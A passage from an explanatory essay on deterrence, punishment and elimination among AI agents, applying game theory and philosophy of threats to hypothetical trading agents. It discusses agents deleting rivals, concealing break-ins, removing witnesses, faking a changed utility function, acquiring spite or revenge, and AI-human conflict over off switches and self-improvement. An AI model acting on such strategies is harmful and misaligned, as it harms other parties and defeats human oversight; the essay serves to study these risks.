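An opponent also needs a reason to surrender. Suppose A and B are already trying to disable each other, and A would win nine times out of ten. If A deletes every opponent it can, including those that give up, B should keep fighting, because a 10 percent chance of survival is better than none. If survival is all B cares about, it will surrender if it thinks A is more than 10 percent likely to spare it. So B doesn't need to trust A very much when A is far stronger.

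A very strong agent may not care whether its opponent surrenders, though, because it loses little by fighting. The incentive to surrender matters most when the sides are more evenly matched, or when an opponent with nothing to lose can do a lot of damage. For example, if B could publish A's confidential trading strategy in B's last minutes online, A would have good reason to let B survive if it surrendered.

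Onlookers also notice whether offenders that stop are spared. If A deletes B for cheating repeatedly after several warnings, other traders can conclude that stopping would keep them safe. If A deletes B a week after B stopped cheating, they may conclude that stopping is pointless. Elimination can therefore be part of a good deterrence system if A keeps it for the worst offences and opponents believe they can avoid it.

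### What happens when people can punish each other

Most of the experimental evidence on punishment comes from people playing public goods games. In these games, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among all members. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each member does best by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

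Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published a well-known version in 2002. Groups of four played six rounds without punishment and six in which members could pay one unit to reduce another member's earnings by three. The groups changed after every round, and players knew they would never meet the same person again. Sigmund (2007) reports that contributions fell without punishment and quickly rose to almost 100 percent with it.

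People in Fehr and Gächter's experiment paid to punish even though they could gain nothing from it themselves. Others may gain, as Elster (2005) explains, because if A punishes B for cheating, B may later behave better towards C. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to negative emotions towards those who contributed little. An agent that cares only about its own future payoffs would have no such reason to punish strangers, so we can't infer from the experiment whether it would. The experiment is good evidence that punishment can change the behaviour of people who expect it.

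It is less clear whether punishing benefits the punisher. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in anonymous pairs, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. Cooperating meant paying 1 unit to give the other player 2 units in one version and 3 in another. Cheating meant taking 1 unit from the other player. Some participants could also pay 1 unit to make the other player lose 4.

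The option to punish increased cooperation from 21.2 to 52.4 percent of decisions in the first version of the experiment and from 43.0 to 59.7 percent in the second. But average earnings didn't change significantly, because punishment cost both players money. The people who punished most tended to earn least, and in the first version the five highest earners never punished. Punishment sometimes led to retaliation. In one pairing, a player punished a partner who had cheated, the partner punished back, and they ended with losses of 20 and 14 units.

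The title is somewhat misleading under the definition of punishment used here, because the top earners did respond to cheating, usually by cheating in return, which also imposes a cost on the other player for what it did. In the first version, cheating instead of cooperating left the other player 3 units worse off and saved the responder 2 units. The special punishment option hurt the other player twice as much but saved the responder nothing. This fits the calculation at the start of the section, in which A deters B just by withholding cooperation for two rounds.

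The experiment also gave players little chance to profit from punishing. Interactions lasted just over three rounds on average, and new partners knew nothing about a player's past, so nobody could build a reputation for toughness like the chain store's. Dreber and colleagues accept that punishment might increase average earnings in longer experiments. They also suggest that punishment may have evolved to help individuals dominate others, which would make it more useful for forcing opponents to submit than for getting them to cooperate.

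Some people also punish those who cooperate. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, sometimes enough to cancel out the increase in cooperation that punishment would otherwise have brought. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* lists students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among those who quickly took the chance to cooperate. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, a substantial proportion of students paid to penalise people more generous than themselves.

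Herrmann and colleagues found that people punished cooperators more often in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Trading agents built by different companies might have no shared norms at all. If agent A punishes agent B and B can't tell which of its actions A is responding to, B may mistake the punishment for an attack and retaliate. Eliminating the wrong agent could be even worse, because A can't undo it after discovering the mistake.

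### Who pays for enforcement

Punishment that benefits a whole group is a kind of public good. Suppose ten traders would each gain 3 if somebody made B stop cheating, but whoever punishes B loses 4. Together they would gain 30, but the trader who punished B would lose more than it gained, so each waits for another to act. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) calls this the second-order free-rider problem. Agents who don't cooperate create the first-order problem, and the second-order problem is that others don't punish them.

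The group could punish traders who fail to punish, but then somebody has to punish those who neglect that duty, and so on without end. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe several ways to avoid this. The members can pay into a fund in advance, which exposes non-contributors before anyone commits an offence. They can let punishers keep some of what they take from offenders, although this also gives punishers a reason to accuse the innocent, as the Portuguese Inquisition did. Or they can reward punishers with a good reputation, which makes others want to deal with them.

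Dasgupta and Musolesi tested some of these mechanisms on populations of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Letting agents punish their own partners increased cooperation, and worked better when agents could also choose partners by reputation. Letting them punish agents that had cheated someone else produced more cooperation than this direct punishment, but the populations that used direct punishment earned significantly more in total. As in the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, more cooperation didn't necessarily mean higher earnings.

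Free-riding also affects elimination, but sometimes less. If deleting B costs only 2, any one of the ten traders would gain by doing it alone, even though none would pay 4 to punish B. So the group might lose B's trade even when it could benefit from keeping it, because elimination takes only one willing trader. The chain store doesn't have this problem, since it faces all the rivals itself and gets the whole benefit of deterring them. For the same reason, a large agent that deals with everyone on the exchange is more likely to pay for punishment than a small one.

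### Deterred or just gone?

People also respond to the threat of removal. In *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2005), Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let participants vote to expel members of their group. Contributions rose to nearly 100 percent of what people had available, and the groups earned significantly more than groups without the option. In Dreber and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, earnings stayed about the same. One possible reason for the difference is that a threat of expulsion costs nothing when everybody contributes.

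Expulsion from a group in a laboratory experiment is much milder than deletion. It can also increase contributions either by frightening people into contributing or by removing those who don't, and these effects are hard to separate. The same problem makes it hard to measure how much prison deters crime, because longer sentences both frighten potential offenders and keep convicted ones locked up for longer.

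Daniel Kessler and Steven Levitt (1999), in *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, looked for a case where deterrence could be measured separately from incapacitation, the crime prevented by keeping offenders locked up. In 1982, California voters passed Proposition 8, which lengthened sentences for repeat offenders convicted of certain serious crimes. These offenders would have gone to prison anyway, so the added years could have no incapacitating effect until the original sentences would have ended. Any immediate fall in crime would therefore have to come from deterrence. Kessler and Levitt estimated that the law reduced the crimes it covered by 4 percent in the first year and 8 percent after three years.

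Cheryl Webster, Anthony Doob and Franklin Zimring challenged this in 2006. Kessler and Levitt had used crime figures from every other year. When Webster and her colleagues added the missing years, they found that the fall had begun before the law passed and didn't speed up afterwards. Levitt rejected their criticism, but the dispute makes his study with Kessler weak evidence that harsher sentences deter.

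A could make the same mistake when judging its own policy. If B placed 40 percent of the fake orders on the exchange, and the total falls by 40 percent after A deletes B, the deletion probably hasn't deterred anybody. To find out, A would have to check whether the remaining traders are placing fewer fake orders than before.

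## What information does an agent gain or give away by each choice?

So far, agent A has mostly known what it needed to know, such as how likely agent B is to comply and whether B placed the fake orders. A real agent would have to estimate these things. Whether A punishes B or deletes it affects how much A can still learn, and how much B and everyone else learn about A.

### Testing an opponent's strength and resolve

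Fighting uses up resources, so two rational opponents should normally find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. In one of his examples, two states have to divide $100, and a war would cost each $20. If each is certain it would win everything, each expects $80 from war, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

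The states could resolve this by sharing what they know about their own forces. One of Fearon's two main explanations for war is that states have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If A backed down whenever B claimed it would fight to the end, B would always make that claim, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluff.

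A costly act is more convincing than a warning, as long as a less determined party wouldn't take it. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and fighting limited engagements. Suppose B doesn't know whether stopping the fake orders is worth $27,000 to A or only $3,000. A could send a warning in either case, but a week of outbidding costs A $4,000, so it would do that only if stopping the orders were worth the larger amount. B can therefore learn from a limited penalty that A is serious before either side has tried to delete the other.

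A also learns something if B keeps cheating even though it loses by doing so, but probably more about B's resolve than its strength. Fearon notes that leaders in international crises very often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. He knew of no clear case in which they took an opponent's stubbornness as evidence of its military strength.

Strength may be especially hard to judge when the opponent is an AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's argument to conflict between humans and AI systems. He argues that there is no obvious way to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a conflict. There have also been no such wars to learn from, and so much uncertainty may make bluffing work better than usual. This uncertainty makes a limited test of strength more valuable but also riskier, since Fearon points out that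 costly signals can themselves increase the chance of war.

### Opponents that will grow stronger

Fearon's other main explanation is that opponents may be unable to commit to a deal, even if they know everything about each other. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger can only retaliate for a betrayal he survives.

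Suppose A and B are dividing $100, fighting costs each of them $20, and whoever strikes first has a 90 percent chance of winning. Each expects $70 from a surprise attack, so each would need at least $70 to choose peace. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this extreme between states. Such advantages could be more common between programs if one can delete another in seconds, though good backups would reduce them.

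A similar problem arises when a weak opponent will soon be strong. Suppose A and B compete for profits of 1 a week, worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. A would win a fight today with 90 percent probability, but B is due for an upgrade that will cut this to 40 percent from next week onwards. Fighting costs A 2, and the winner keeps all the profits. A can then compare:

Fighting now: 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

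Waiting: 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 10 − 2) = 2.8

The value of waiting assumes that B lets A have all of this week's profits. After the upgrade, B only has to give A enough to keep it from fighting, which is worth 2. Both sides would do better if B promised A 75 percent of the profits forever, since that is worth 7.5 to A and 2.5 to B, while B can expect at most 1 from a fight now. But B would gain by breaking the promise once it was stronger. A therefore attacks, even if it is sure that B would never attack it.

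This is probably the best informational argument for elimination, although A lacks a promise it can believe rather than information about B. An ordinary punishment, such as a week of outbidding B, doesn't help because B still gets its upgrade. A penalty that limits B's growth might help. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give up some sources of its new strength to avoid an attack, so B might agree to a permanent cap on its computing power if A could check that B kept to it.

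A dispute with an AI may be about how powerful the AI can become. Goldstein's examples are whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may keep an off switch. Any compromise on these questions is hard to sustain because it changes the balance of power. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

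### Punishing the wrong opponent

A may also be unsure who cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a member secretly produces too much, but also when demand is weak. The members agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed time before resuming the agreement.

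In equilibrium, no cartel member ever cheats. Weak demand causes every price war, and all the members know this. They still have to fight the price wars, because if they ignored low prices, each of them would gain by overproducing.

Green and Porter describe an industry in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. The agreement holds for about 40 weeks at a time, so the members spend a fifth of their time in price wars. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel in the 1880s. If the members instead ended the agreement permanently after the first low price, it would have about a 27 percent chance of lasting a year, even if nobody cheated.

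Members of this cartel can't single out a suspect, so they all suffer. A may be able to single out B, but it could still easily be wrong. Suppose B cheats in 1 percent of weeks. A's monitoring software flags B in 95 percent of the weeks when it cheats and in 2.5 percent of the weeks when it doesn't. The probability that B is guilty when the software flags it is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.025) ≈ 0.28

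About 72 percent of the flags are false alarms, although the software rarely flags an honest week. If B's trade is worth 2 a week to A, A loses 18 in present value by deleting an innocent B and 1.8 by suspending it for the next week. After one flag, A's expected loss from acting against an innocent B is therefore about 13 if it deletes B and 1.3 if it suspends B.

A can also use a temporary penalty to gather evidence. If fake orders keep appearing while B is suspended, someone else is placing them. If they stop, B looks guilty, although the real culprit might have paused to frame it. A could also leave B running and wait to see whether the software flags it again. If a cheating B would cheat again the next week, and the software's errors are independent from week to week, a second flag would raise the probability of guilt to about 94 percent.

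If a penalty is light, A may have to impose it on weaker evidence to deter cheating, and it will then punish more honest traders. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Green Porter Model and APS1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce wrote that using a less severe punishment in more situations generally loses efficiency, because it distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well. A may therefore do better with a heavy penalty that it rarely uses. But even a heavy penalty can be temporary, and A has a strong reason to make it so if it might later find out that it was wrong.

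### Getting the message across

Punishment can change B's behaviour in the way A wants only if B can tell what it was for and what would end it. Green and Porter's cartel members know both in advance, but trading agents from different companies might not. If A outbids B for a week without explanation, B could conclude that A objects to fake orders, that A needs the same stock, or that A is trying to drive it off the exchange. A can avoid some of this confusion by naming the offence and saying when the outbidding will stop. The explanation takes almost no effort, and the outbidding gives B a reason to take it seriously.

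B must also believe the penalty is limited. Goldstein, drawing on Schelling, argues that armies limit wars partly by stopping at lines both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians, so a conflict with them may have fewer such lines. In his example, two sides get 0.4 each from a limited war and 0.1 each from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. So each should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If A breaks into B's servers just to slow them down, B may reasonably expect deletion to follow and respond as if it will.

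Some AI opponents keep no memory between sessions. If B is one of them and starts a new session each morning, a penalty on Monday won't affect what it does on Tuesday. A would have to put the message somewhere B will read it, such as a notice on the exchange, or punish B quickly enough for it to react within the same session. A could also use the penalty to influence B's developers, who will remember it and can change B's instructions.

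Suppose B's company runs a thousand copies of B, and A punishes one. The other 999 learn nothing unless the copies share their records. Deleting one copy achieves even less, since the company can start another. But A can learn a lot from punishing one copy, because the others run the same program and will probably react in much the same way. A could try several penalties on different copies and then use the one that works best.

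An operator may also replace B before the punishment outweighs the gain from cheating. In the earlier example, fake orders earned B an extra $30, and A's response cost it $10 in every later week, a loss with a present value of $90. If there is a 50 percent chance each week that the operator replaces B, and B cares only about its own earnings, the expected loss falls to about $8, and cheating is still profitable. If B cares about its company's profits instead, the loss is still $90 as long as A keeps punishing the replacement. So A needs to know whose losses B cares about. A may do better to punish the company, which might then install a more honest agent.

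### What the agent exposes

When A punishes B, B also learns that A is hostile, what A can do, and perhaps where A is operating from. Fearon describes a similar trade-off before Japan attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence about Russia's weaknesses, but it couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

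In the same way, if A punishes B by exploiting a flaw in B's servers, B may fix the flaw. In the cost model, this reduces the value of punishing first from 7.5 to 3.0, because deleting B later would be harder and riskier. This is still better than the −1.0 from deleting B immediately, but only because B is a useful trading partner. If B were useless, A would do better to use the flaw once, to delete B. A could also avoid the problem by outbidding B, which doesn't reveal that A can break into anything.

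If A punishes B instead of eliminating it, B can also tell its owner, the exchange or the police what A did, and it can make up things that A didn't do. The risk to A depends on what it has to hide. Outbidding a rival is legal, so a complaint about it would do A little harm, but evidence of a break-in might get A shut down.

Eliminating B removes a witness, but it can attract much more attention than punishing B. B's owner will notice that B is gone and may have logs stored elsewhere. When a person disappears, family and colleagues look for them, and the police may investigate. Suppose a punished B would report A half the time, and A would lose 50 if reported. Suppose also that investigators would trace a deletion to A only 20 percent of the time, but A would then lose 200. Deletion is less likely to expose A in this example, but it is still the worse choice because A's expected loss is 40,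 compared with 25 for punishment.

If A deletes B and nobody finds out, A gains no reputation that would deter the other traders. A also loses the chance to learn whom B contacts, how B responds to pressure, and whether somebody else was giving B orders.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Software agents might avoid some of these problems by showing each other how they work. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) starts from an earlier result about programs that can read each other's code before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If each program cooperates only when the other's code is identical to its own, neither side can gain by submitting a different program. Both sides can therefore cooperate without future rounds in which to punish cheating.

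Showing everything can be dangerous, though. In one of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. Suppose the attacker gains 10 if a sneak attack hits the weak point and loses 15 if it misses. If the weak point is equally likely to be in either of two locations, attacking is worth −2.5 on average, so the other country won't attack. After the inspection, it would know the location, and attacking would be worth 10. The strong country may therefore refuse the inspection and fight a war that both sides would rather avoid. Similarly, B might be unable to prove that it can survive an attack without showing A where its backups are.

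Under DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, conditional disclosure, each agent reveals its private information only to agents whose programs commit them to reveal theirs and then keep to an agreed outcome. If one agent deviates, the others share information only among themselves and punish the deviator. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an equilibrium of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each agent at least what it could expect while the others were punishing it. These outcomes include efficient ones, so in principle the agents never have to fight just to find out who is stronger.

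Another version doesn't require identical programs. Each program simulates the others and cooperates if they would cooperate with it. To keep the simulations from running forever, each program has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation.

In theory, agents like these could avoid both of Fearon's problems, because they could verify each other's strength and B could bind itself to keep paying A after its upgrade. Mutual inspection could also help with attribution if B's code showed whether it was built to place fake orders. It would make limited punishment safer, because B could check that A's program would stop after a week.

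DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current AI systems don't have these abilities. An agent would have to prove that the code it shares is the code it runs, and the other side may read private information straight from that code. They suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't. But an agent's commitments may be hard to find among the parameters of a neural network, and agents from different developers may need those developers' help to interpret each other's networks.

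Even if A can read B's commitment, B's operator could retrain or replace B the next day, so A would also need some assurance from the operator, perhaps a contract or a deposit. Inspection also does not pacify an agent that simply wants to hurt its opponent, though the opponent might learn of the danger in time. Agents whose developers already cooperate are probably the most likely to benefit from inspection soon. Rival agents from companies that guard their code would still have to rely on costly signals and imperfect evidence.

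## Why would an agent carry out a threat that has already failed?

Suppose the exchange will close on Friday, and agents A and B will never deal with each other again. On Thursday, B can place one last batch of fake orders, which would earn it 3 and cost A 6 (in thousands of dollars, as before). A has warned B that it will respond by outbidding it all Friday, which would cost A 4 and B 10. If B cheats anyway, A has already lost the 6. Retaliating would raise A's loss to 10 and gain it nothing, because A won't deal with B again and has no later rivals to deter. An agent that decides afresh on Friday morning therefore doesn't retaliate. B can work this out on Thursday, so it ignores the warning and cheats.

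A would do better if it couldn't change its mind. Cheating would then gain B 3 but lose it 10, so B would normally stay honest. Even if B misread the warning and cheated one time in ten, A's expected loss would be only 1, compared with a certain loss of 6 if B knows that A will back down. So A can have good reason to commit itself in advance to a punishment, even though it won't have any reason to carry it out once B has cheated.

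This problem is smaller for threats of elimination. If the exchange stayed open and B kept cheating, the threatening agent could still gain by deleting B after the threat had failed, because deletion would prevent the next fake order. B can see that, so it has more reason to believe the threat. Punishment benefits the agent only if it changes what somebody does later, so an agent that relies on punishment has more need to bind itself to its threats.

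### Intending to do what would be wrong

Philosophers examined this problem during the Cold War, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It has to mean the threat, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. The nation would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

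Kavka drew three paradoxes from this case. The first is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but this one can deter the opponent, and if it does, the act never happens. The second is that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention. To rationally intend something, an agent has to see good enough reasons for doing it, and neither willpower nor a pledge supplies any. The third is that a good agent might therefore be right to corrupt itself, for instance through a re-education programme that makes it willing to retaliate. By the same reasoning, an agent that was already vengeful might do wrong by reforming.

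The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice their moral integrity, because acting justifiably preserves it. Kavka replied that a person can act rightly by starting a process that later makes them a worse person. This seems correct, and it is easier to picture with software, because a developer can replace a well-behaved program with a vengeful one overnight.

A more practical objection is that bluffing would usually work better than self-corruption. Kavka accepted that bluffing is generally promising, so few real situations fit his description. He added that a defender could bluff while trying to acquire the real intention. But AI agents that can read each other's code can't easily bluff, so the problem could be common among them even though it is rare between states.

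Kavka was writing about morality, but A's problem is about self-interest. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis treated these as two versions of one paradox and gave the same answer to both. He thought it could be right to form the intention and wrong to act on it, without contradiction, because forming the intention and later retaliating are different actions. On his view, A should bind itself on Wednesday if it can, but retaliating on Friday would still be a mistake.

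### Can it be rational to follow through?

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is also rational to act on it, as long as nothing unforeseen has happened in the meantime. MacIntosh (1991) sets out the reasoning in *Retaliation Rationalized*. If retaliating were irrational, a rational agent would know that it was never going to retaliate, so it couldn't sincerely intend to and couldn't deter anyone. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent should choose the disposition that serves it best overall and then act on it, even when the particular act leaves the agent worse off.

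MacIntosh points out that this sounds like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were. He also reports a sharper objection by Mark Vorobej, which uses Gauthier's own standard. On Wednesday, A's best disposition is a readiness to retaliate. By Friday, deterrence has failed, and A's best disposition is a readiness to do nothing. If A should have the best disposition, it should change dispositions on Friday and not retaliate. A knows this on Wednesday, which brings back the original problem.

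Gauthier could reply that a disposition could never have deterred B if A would drop it so easily. That is true, but it only explains why A would like to be unable to reconsider. It doesn't show that reconsidering would be a mistake.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew part of his earlier claim and distinguished threats from assurances. In one of his examples, a farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. The neighbour will help with the harvest only if the farmer sincerely assures him of help in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once he has received the help, he gains nothing by returning it. But giving the assurance and keeping it still leaves him better off than harvesting alone. Gauthier thought this made it rational for the farmer to keep his word.

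Gauthier concluded, however, that carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational. Suppose two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops helping. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer worse off than if he had never made it. The same is true of A, which loses 10 by retaliating but would have lost only 6 if it had made no threat.

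Gauthier made an exception for threats that belong to a policy. Suppose A makes the same threat to 20 traders on 20 exchanges that are about to close, and it works on 18 of the traders. A loses 10 to each of the two that defy it, or 20 in total. Without the policy, all 20 would have cheated and A would have lost 120. The policy leaves A 100 better off even after it retaliates twice, so Gauthier would count the retaliation as rational. His own example is a firm that retaliates against every competitor that cuts prices, even where the price war costs the firm more than it gains.

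But this exception has a limit. A might threaten to crash its own company's systems along with B's, even though A would lose 1,000 by doing so. If the threat fails only once in a thousand times, A's expected loss is about 1, so in advance the threat looks well worth making. But if it fails, A would lose far more by carrying it out than it had gained from the whole policy. Gauthier called this an apocalyptic threat and argued that a rational agent couldn't sincerely make one, even if doing so would have saved it from disaster.

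The exception for policies also seems open to Vorobej's objection. If nobody will hear what A does, it can keep what it gained from the 18 traders that complied and skip the two retaliations. Gauthier answers that skipping them would be incompatible with the policy, but by then A may have no further use for it. Gauthier also suspected that threats might be pointless among fully rational agents, because the best response to a threatener may be a policy of ignoring threats.

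Roko's basilisk is an extreme case of the same problem. In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to create it. Such an AI would already exist by the time it could punish anyone, so the punishment couldn't bring it about sooner. Any benefit would have to come from people's fear beforehand, and the AI would keep that benefit whether or not it followed through. People also couldn't tell a future AI that punishes from one that doesn't, because nobody can inspect a program that hasn't been written. This undermines the usual defence of the idea, which is that people might predict what the AI would do and act accordingly.

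Brams and Kilgour argue that Gauthier's reasoning makes sense only when a prior commitment guarantees that the retaliator will carry out its threats. For predicting what an AI agent will do, whether it has made such a commitment matters more than whether retaliation is rational, because a committed agent may retaliate either way.

### Giving up the choice

Schelling described many ways to make such a commitment in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*. The simplest is to give up options. An enemy may keep advancing on an army with a bridge behind it, hoping the army will retreat. Once the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to decide whether to attack an opponent that can only fight. The Greek commander Xenophon did something similar by placing his men with their backs to a ravine. When he attacked, he left the defenders a way out. Schelling argued that when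 both sides want to avoid a collision, the side that leaves the other with the last chance to prevent it often has the advantage.

A could do something like this by giving a broker its Friday bids on Wednesday. It would tell the broker to place them if the exchange confirmed a fake order by B, and to ignore any later instruction to cancel. B would then know that the outcome depended only on its own choice.

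A defender can also hand the decision to someone or something more likely to retaliate. Schelling mentions proposals to give nuclear weapons directly to West German troops, on the theory that they would be less reluctant than Americans to use them. Kavka notes that the stand-in could be a person known to be eager to punish, a machine programmed to retaliate automatically, or the defender's own future self, once it has changed enough to be willing to retaliate.

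Machines have the advantage that they don't reconsider whether a threat is worth carrying out when the time comes. In 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Thomas Schelling doubted that the American government could rely on threats like this, because the Soviets would expect it to think again and offer one more chance. He thought the government had to put itself in a position where it would have to react, or where failing to react would do it overwhelming harm.

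An automatic response also goes ahead when it is triggered by mistake. The monitoring software in the previous section wrongly flags B in 2.5 percent of its honest weeks. If A set the software to trigger a week of outbidding automatically, A would punish an honest B about 1.3 times a year, at a cost to itself of about 5. If the software triggered deletion instead, A would have a 73 percent chance of deleting an honest B within a year. It is therefore more important that B can survive the punishment when the commitment is harder to cancel.

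The target must also know about the commitment and be able to respond to it. Schelling thought that a threat of all-out war over even minor offences could work if the Soviet leaders believed it, understood exactly what would trigger it and had control over their own actions. If B has fixed instructions from its operator to place fake orders, it will place them whatever A has committed to do, and A will then take a loss to carry out a threat that could never have prevented them.

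An agent's character can also commit it to carrying out a threat. Schelling cites Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists walks safely past the London police because he carries explosives and they believe he would set them off. Their belief protects him even if he would never do it. Schelling thought governments could make little use of this, because character is hard to change and becoming a fanatic is a large sacrifice to make for a convincing threat. An AI agent might be able to change its character much more easily.

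### Changing what the agent wants

MacIntosh's solution to the paradox is that an agent should sometimes change its preferences. If a liking for revenge would better serve A's present preferences, A has reason to acquire it. Retaliating on Friday would then fit A's preferences. Lewis had found a similar idea only partly satisfactory. He said that an implanted desire that clashes with everything else an agent wants can make retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because retaliating satisfies that one desire at the expense of the rest.

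*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) applies this idea to an advanced AI. A utility function is a rule that assigns a score to every outcome, and a rational agent takes the actions that it expects to score highest. An agent normally has reason to keep this rule unchanged. A machine that wants only paperclips would refuse to be changed into one that wants thumbtacks, because it would expect the change to result in fewer paperclips.

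Miller and colleagues argue that carrying out a failed threat can be worthwhile when other agents are watching. They quote the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who suggested that an agent might add a term to its utility function "which encourages revenge even if it is costly". If opponents can see the term, it may deter them from attacking.

In the trading example, A might change its utility function so that each dollar B loses after cheating counts as a gain of 50 cents. On Friday, retaliation would still cost A 4, but B's loss of 10 would now count as a gain of 5, so A would prefer to retaliate. If B can see this, it will normally stay honest. Judged by A's original goals, the change cuts its expected loss from 6 to 1, so A had good reason to make it.

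Such a term makes this threat credible if its weight is above 40 cents. But if the term has no limit and the exchange stays open, A will gain 1 by outbidding B every week, even after B has stopped cheating, so B would have no reason to stop. A might even keep B running in order to keep hurting it, unless A counted deletion as a greater harm. A safer term would apply only to a fixed penalty for each proven offence.

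According to Miller and colleagues, an AI will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its old one, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the new function. An AI far stronger than everyone else would have no reason to change. One with a few powerful rivals might change somewhat. If many equally advanced AIs were struggling to survive, they might give up nearly all their original goals to influence one another.

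The paper presents this as an exception to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The exception applies only to a strong version of the thesis, in which the claim holds in every environment. An AI with no rivals could still be very intelligent and want only paperclips.

An agent's reputation may also be less valuable if the agent can rewrite itself. An agent that breaks its word can win back trust by visibly changing its utility function, so it has less to lose by breaking it. Other agents know this and rely less on its reputation. They may also distrust an agent that could bind itself to honesty but chooses not to.

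The same method can protect an agent against threats. If A gave itself a large penalty for giving in to blackmail, potential blackmailers would probably leave it alone. Miller and colleagues admit it is hard to say what counts as blackmail. A barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is also making a demand and refusing to budge.

This causes trouble when both sides do it. In another of their examples, two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing from each other. Similarly, if A has bound itself to punish every offence and B has bound itself never to yield to threats, A's threat will fail and A will carry it out. Commitment makes a threat more likely to succeed if the opponent is still free to give in, but more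 destructive if the opponent has already bound itself to refuse.

B also has to worry that the change isn't real. A would best serve its original goals by convincing B that it had adopted the new utility function without doing so. Failing that, A might adopt the new function but hide code that would later restore the old one. The changed A wouldn't want to be switched back, so it would have to spend resources searching for tricks left by its earlier self. Miller and colleagues accept that this reduces the benefit of changing.

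The argument is purely theoretical and assumes that an AI has a utility function it can edit precisely and show to others. Systems built from neural networks usually have no separate component of that kind, so an agent that wanted to acquire a taste for revenge would probably have to retrain itself, and B would find the result hard to verify. But training could also produce this taste without anyone, including the agent, having chosen it.

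### How training could produce spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 paper from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, is the fullest discussion of this possibility. Spite, as defined earlier, includes vengefulness, hostility to a particular group and a general wish to harm others. Macé and colleagues expect any of these to make conflicts worse. When a fight destroys resources on both sides, a spiteful agent minds its own losses less because it values its opponent's losses. It also enjoys winning more, because the opponent ends up with less. The paper also describes four ways training could produce spite.

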